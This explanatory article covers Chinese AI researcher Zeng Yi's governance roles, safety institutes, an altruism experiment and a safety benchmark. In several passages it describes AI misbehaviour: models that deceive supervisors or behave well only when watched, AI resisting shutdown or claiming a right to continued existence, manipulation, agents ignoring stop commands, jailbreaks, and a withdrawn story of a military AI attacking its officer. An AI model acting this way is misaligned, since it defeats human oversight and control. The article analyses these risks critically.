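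A state-funded Chinese index that ranks China first invites suspicion, although the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes another Chinese index that ranks the United States first. A more serious objection concerns what the scores omit. AGILE's legal indicators record whether a law exists but provide little information about enforcement. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) located the index's value in the gaps it reveals, not in the ranking, because some countries have strong strategies but weak enforcement. AGILE also has no separate indicator for misuse of AI by the state, including mass surveillance. The rival *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) has one, although its makers admit that a serious violator can still score relatively well in other areas.

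### Misunderstanding or rivalry

In 2020 Zeng and four co-authors from Cambridge and Peking University published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argued that mistrust between China and the West comes more from misunderstanding, and less from clashing values, than people tend to think. They added that the two sides can agree on a practical rule for different reasons even where their values differ. They proposed modest remedies, such as translating key documents, exchanging students and moving conferences between continents.

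Language gives the argument some support. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so two officials can agree on the need for "AI safety" and have different policies in mind. But some disputes would remain even with perfect translation. Critics of gait recognition understand what the police want it for. When the UN created a scientific panel on AI, the United States objected that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate", which is a disagreement about power. The paper's case is strongest for narrow technical cooperation, where neither side has to give up much.

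The partnership was still active in October 2025, when Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the co-authors, chaired a session on AI governance with Zeng in Beijing, according to ANSO (2025), an alliance of science organisations. The two also inaugurated a research network called AIR Net there, according to Liu Chao Lab (2025).

Zeng joined the World Health Organization's expert group on AI in health in 2019 and UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics in 2020. The UNESCO group prepared a draft, governments negotiated it, and UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding, and too many people shaped it for any clause to be safely credited to Zeng. He later sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which in 2024 recommended an international scientific panel. The General Assembly approved the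 panel's 40 members in February 2026. The two from China were Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud.

Zeng also served on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report 2025, an attempt to establish what scientists agree on about advanced AI. The panel gave advice, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text with a separate team. In China, Zeng has co-chaired the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, since 2024. In March 2026 the organisation was drafting the first of a planned series of annual reports on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models), for release at its Wuzhen summit that year (World Internet Conference, 2026).

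### CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several Chinese groups then competed to become China's equivalent. Zeng was early, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide at the UN with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The body that emerged, CnAISDA, has a Chinese name almost identical to the one on the slide.

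DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gave the first list of CnAISDA's members: CASIA, BAAI, Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two think tanks linked to the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. Zeng's own institute, Beijing-AISI, founded the previous September, was not on the list. This may be because Beijing-AISI answers to the city while CnAISDA represents the country, or because of rivalry, but neither explanation is documented. Zeng himself was not excluded, since CnAISDA's website featured him among its experts.

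Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, as are Xue Lan, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who became the network's main public voice. BAAI, which led the release of the Beijing principles, has the same membership status as CASIA. BAAI's place on the US Entity List makes some foreign partners wary of working with the network.

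The launch date depends on whether one counts the website, which was online by 6 February 2025, or the inaugural event, which DigiChina expected on 11 February, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues give only the month, February. An earlier website with the same Chinese name, but no named members, existed by September 2024.

Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise called CnAISDA more of an "engagement platform" than a supervision system, but it has the same three authors and so adds little independent support. As evidence against that conclusion, the article reports that an official of the state planning commission had confirmed government backing,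 and that companies renewed their safety commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, although DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign again.

CnAISDA describes its role as wider than representing China. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account from Tsinghua, says it also advances research on safety evaluation and promotes standards. The network's members do such work. At the dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2026, researchers presented safety benchmarks and a way to grade the maturity of an organisation's safety practices. But they presented these as work by Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the account mentions no testing by CnAISDA itself. CASIA was still listed as a founding member, though none of the speakers named in the account came from there.

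## Zeng Yi's safety research and warnings about advanced AI

Zeng Yi has helped to write or run many of the principles, standards and ethics committees that constrain AI from outside, but he doesn't think such constraints alone can make very advanced AI safe. His research group at CASIA has been trying to build something like a conscience into AI systems themselves.

### Why rules might not be enough

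Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that today's method of aligning models, which trains them towards the answers human raters prefer, works only while people can judge those answers. A system far more capable than its supervisors could produce work they can't assess, or behave well only when watched. Supervision by a weaker AI may not help, because the stronger system could deceive it. They also argue that nobody can write rules in advance that cover every case, because values differ between cultures and change over time.

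The next premise, taken from biology by way of the philosopher Patricia Churchland, is that morality in mammals began with care for offspring and gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups, sustained by fear of exclusion and pleasure in affection. Zeng and colleagues conclude that moral behaviour rests on a sense of self, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and empathy, so safe AI needs all three built in. They argue that it also needs outside oversight, because an AI relying on its own sense of justice may misjudge what people want in a moral dilemma.

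The biology shows how one group of animals came to behave morally, but not that a machine has to take the same route. Nor does it show that the route is reliable, since people with a normal sense of self and normal empathy still do terrible things. Zeng and colleagues also argue, on philosophical grounds, that moral knowledge needs understanding, understanding needs thinking, and only something with a sense of self can think. They cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", but Descartes argued from thinking to existence, which leaves open whether a thing needs a sense of itself before it can think.

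### BrainCog and the boy in the vat

CASIA officially founded Zeng's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab in April 2015. Its early projects included simulations of a mouse's hippocampus and part of a cat's visual cortex. The lab later built BrainCog, a software platform for spiking neural networks. Each unit in an ordinary neural network passes on a number at every step, whereas a spiking unit adds up its incoming signals, with the total slowly leaking away, and sends a single pulse only when that total crosses a threshold. The unit then resets. Most units are silent most of the time, which can save energy on suitable chips.

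The lab's moral experiments run on the same platform. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on a famous story about Sima Guang, an eleventh-century scholar who as a boy smashed a water vat to save a drowning playmate. CASIA funded part of the work, as did CAS, the city of Beijing and the national science foundation.

The simulated world is a grid of seven by five squares. The agent earns one point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can move, wait, or smash every vat next to it, and in some layouts a person is stuck in one of the vats. There is no reward for a rescue and no penalty for breaking vats. An agent that walks into a vat stays there for the rest of the round, so it can learn the consequences of being trapped.

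To make the agent care about more than points, the team had it imagine N other sets of rewards, scattered at random. For each set i it learns Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a), roughly the most it could collect after taking action a in situation s. It then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅. The penalty for side effects is

R<sub>nse</sub> = average over i of |min(0, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅))|.

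Nobody can mend a smashed vat, so smashing one closes off some of the imagined rewards and incurs the penalty. The empathy term makes the comparison from the other person's position:

R<sub>emp</sub> = average over i of [Q<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>other</sub>, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>other</sub>, ∅)].

A trapped person can reach few rewards, so the agent scores well by freeing them. Apart from a constant divisor, the agent learns to maximise its ordinary points, minus α times the penalty, plus β times the empathy term. The researchers choose α and β.

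Tong and colleagues compared this agent with DQN, a standard learning method that maximises only the points. In a layout where a rescue required a detour, DQN rescued nobody, while the new agent rescued the person in 99.8 per cent of the last hundred training rounds. The new agent's rescue rate was at least 99.5 per cent in all four layouts with a trapped person. DQN's rescue rate reached 98.7 per cent in another of these layouts, but only because the vat blocked its route and it smashed through. Empathy DQN, an earlier method, did well when the vat was close to its route and poorly when it wasn't.

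The results for empty vats are less consistent. The new agent left 99.2 per cent of them intact in the simplest layout, compared with 3.8 per cent for DQN, but it still broke about a third in a more complicated layout.

The team admits that the test environment is too simple and that the agent doesn't comprehend human morality. The paper also overstates its result by calling the agent's altruism "autonomous," because the researchers wrote the empathy term and set its weight. At the lowest weights they tried, the agent went back to smashing empty vats to take a shortcut. The formula also assumes that other people always want more options, so the agent would probably free someone who had locked themselves in for safety.

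The method also worked when the team replaced the ordinary units with spiking ones, so the altruism comes from the reward formula, not from brain-like neurons.

Little of this is likely to carry over to large language models. The calculation requires situations the agent can compare, an obvious way of doing nothing and a known position for the other person. A chatbot advising someone on a divorce has none of these, and its silence could also do harm. Tong and colleagues suggest using language models in later work but did not test one. Estimating how an action would harm other people before taking it may well be useful in a chatbot, but the rescue rates are not evidence for or against that.

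### What super co-alignment asks of humans

Zeng and colleagues call the full programme super co-alignment. In its external part, people set limits that AI may not cross and keep the final decision. Because people can't review everything a superintelligence does, automated tools would look for places where its values differ from human values, trace the cause inside the model and correct it. The internal part would give the system its own reasons to respect the limits and to behave well in situations they don't cover. A machine with a rule to keep people safe still has to recognise when someone is in danger. Zeng and colleagues want to start work on the internal part now, while people can still control AI, and compare it to teaching a child.

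Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence should keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for rights such as privacy, dignity and continued existence. Under their draft principles, humans would also have to change, by showing empathy, respecting AI's privacy and adapting their laws. AI would have to ensure safety, act altruistically and accept constraints. The principles apply only to AI that has reached AGI or superintelligence, not to today's chatbots.

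One objection is that a sense of self could make AI more dangerous. A system that cares about its own survival has a reason to resist being switched off, and a principle protecting its existence would help it justify doing so. Theory of mind is also as useful for manipulating people as for helping them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of manipulation, noting that language models can already plant false beliefs in others. They propose combining theory of mind with fixed constraints, empathy and real-time human oversight. But their programme started from the worry that human oversight will fail, so the proposal is more convincing for AI slightly ahead of its supervisors than for a superintelligence.

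Zeng has a better reply on the self. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said superintelligence may develop self-awareness, and that ideally it would then develop its own empathy and altruism. It makes sense to shape a self early if one will emerge anyway, but if it would appear only because someone built it, the programme would create part of the danger it is meant to control. Nobody knows which is true, and much of the case for building a self depends on the answer.

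"Symbiosis" is also poorly defined. The principles include mutual trust and respect for autonomy, but Zeng and colleagues don't explain what should happen when humans and AI disagree. If people decided to shut down a system that claimed a right to exist, the oversight half of the programme would give them the last word, but the shared principles would require them to respect the system's rights and autonomy. The principles also give an engineer very little to test, though Zeng and colleagues candidly call them "a very initial design" for generations of humans and AI to revise and say there is "no guarantee" of harmony.

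### Beijing-AISI and its benchmark

The group's tests of current models are much more concrete. Most come from Beijing-AISI, which the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises, according to Beijing Normal University, one of its partners. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists Zeng as director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment and founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, which studies the more distant effects and risks of AI.

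These bodies share most of their people. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 21 authors, of whom 20 list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation and 18 list Zeng's CASIA lab. The institutions listed on such a paper shouldn't be counted as independent opinions.

The benchmark divides AI risks into 94 types, from hate speech and privacy leaks to self-replication. The team tested 22 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, with direct requests and with five jailbreak methods, which word requests to get round a model's safeguards. The Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, did best overall, with DeepSeek and GPT close behind. Llama looked robust to direct requests, but the jailbreaks raised its failure rate on basic content at least several-fold.

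Nearly all the models did well on familiar dangers such as harmful content. They did worse on autonomous agents, science, robotics, social manipulation and catastrophic risks. Some agents fixated on a goal and ignored human commands to stop, which is similar to the failure the vat experiment is meant to fix. The gap may exist partly because developers have trained against the older risks for years, while the team admits that definitions of the newer ones are still unsettled. The team also found that a DeepSeek version tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the base model, and took this as support for a general trade-off between reasoning and safety, though one pair of models is weak evidence for it.

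Zeng told an American panel in April 2026 that each of the benchmark's 94 risks has a counterpart in human society, because AI learns its bad behaviour from human data. In July he told a forum in Beijing that his team had catalogued 176 types of negative human behaviour and that large models had so far shown fewer than 30 of them (China News Service, 2026). He regards the rest as risks that have yet to surface.

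They may be, but the models may also never show many of them, because developers train against them or because they would require a body or a bank account. The news report doesn't say which models the team examined or how hard it tried to provoke them, and the size of the hidden risk depends on both. The mirror comparison also fits some dangers badly, since people lie and bully, but a model copying itself onto another computer has no human equivalent.

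### From the Security Council to the World Peace Forum

Zeng's public warnings predate the benchmark. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and in May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. That July he briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying there that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind, and that finding them might take decades.

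He also raised AI control of nuclear weapons in the briefing, and has since maintained that people should never hand such decisions to machines. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Many others had argued for this, so the agreement can't be attributed to Zeng. His interest in military AI extends beyond speeches, since the Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi* names him as founding director of a Defense AI and Arms Control Network.

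In a November 2025 lecture at Peking University, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, Zeng described what he called a true case in which a military AI, ordered to eliminate targets at all costs, tried to attack the officer who wanted to stop it. The story closely resembles one that Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told in 2023 and soon withdrew, explaining that it was a thought experiment. If Zeng meant the same story, it isn't evidence of anything a machine has done.

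In late 2025 Zeng signed another open letter, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe. On 9 January 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published its interview with him about superintelligence. In the English excerpts in China Daily, he says that training on human feedback will probably fail for superintelligence, that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and that it is better to slow down a bit. He also praises China's governance initiatives. China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

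At the panel on 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders brought Zeng and Xue Lan together by video with two North American researchers (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. Zeng cited the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that it may be impossible to prove that an AI is perfectly safe. Turing's work implies that no single method can check every possible program for safety, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one carefully limited program. Engineers have produced such proofs for small pieces of software.

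By 4 July, at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, Zeng was making a stronger claim. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, quotes him as saying that nobody will ever build a mathematically safe AI, and that people should therefore never use AI to make their decisions. This goes too far, because people rely on doctors and car brakes without proof that either is perfectly safe. Whether to rely on them depends on how often they fail and whether someone can step in. Guancha also reports his complaint that generative AI is making human brains "flatter".

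Much of Zeng's message has barely changed in three years. At the forum, he used almost the same sentence about extinction as he had at the Security Council, and gave the same explanation, that AI can exploit human weaknesses. He has also kept saying that current AI processes information without understanding it. But his demands have grown from a pause on large experiments to a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

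His use of the ant comparison has also changed. In a March 2024 interview he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and mentioned the fear that it might compete with people for resources. By 2026 he was using the comparison mostly to criticise people. If humans treat weaker animals badly, he asked, why should a superintelligence treat humans well? This argument fits super co-alignment, which assigns half the work to humans. It is harder to reconcile with his advice at the forum that AI should remain a tool, unless he meant only today's AI.

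### How outsiders read him

In a memo, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, lists Zeng's statements alongside speeches by Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang as signs that China is willing to coordinate. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Zeng, unlike Xi, can't commit China. Singer and colleagues, in a more careful study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), write that the experts around CnAISDA "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, and that a speech by Xi suggests these experts may be influencing the leadership.

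Critics saw the same statements as a tactic. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, in the conservative Daily Wire, described the Chinese panellists as closely linked to the Communist Party and presented the event as helping China to hold America back. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's plan for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat was letting any other country set the global standard. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an American AI safety group, said in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) that Washington must negotiate from a position of strength.

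The critics are right that Zeng works inside the state system and praises Chinese policy in public. But his record doesn't fit well with the theory that he only wants to slow America down. A ban on superintelligence would also bind Chinese developers, and he made the case to Chinese readers for going slower, in the Party's newspaper.

The Party's official language has moved closer to Zeng's on the danger of advanced AI, but his proposed remedies still go well beyond it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a November 2026 article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, which warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some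 readers may take it as the journal's own view.

### The move to Renmin University

People's Daily described Zeng as a CASIA researcher in January 2026, as did China Daily on 13 February. On 4 July Guancha described him as a chair professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and head of Beijing-AISI, without mentioning CASIA. He probably moved to Renmin between mid-February and early July. He may have kept a part-time post at CASIA, but neither Guancha nor China News Service mentions one.

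The AI ethics centre that Zeng directed belongs to CASIA, and so does his Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab. The lab's undated profile, *Yi Zeng*, still names him as director of the lab and founding director of the centre. The safety work had begun to shift to Beijing-AISI before he left CASIA. In the vat paper of January 2025, Zeng and his close collaborator Zhao Feifei gave CASIA email addresses for correspondence. In the benchmark paper of February 2026, they gave Beijing-AISI addresses.
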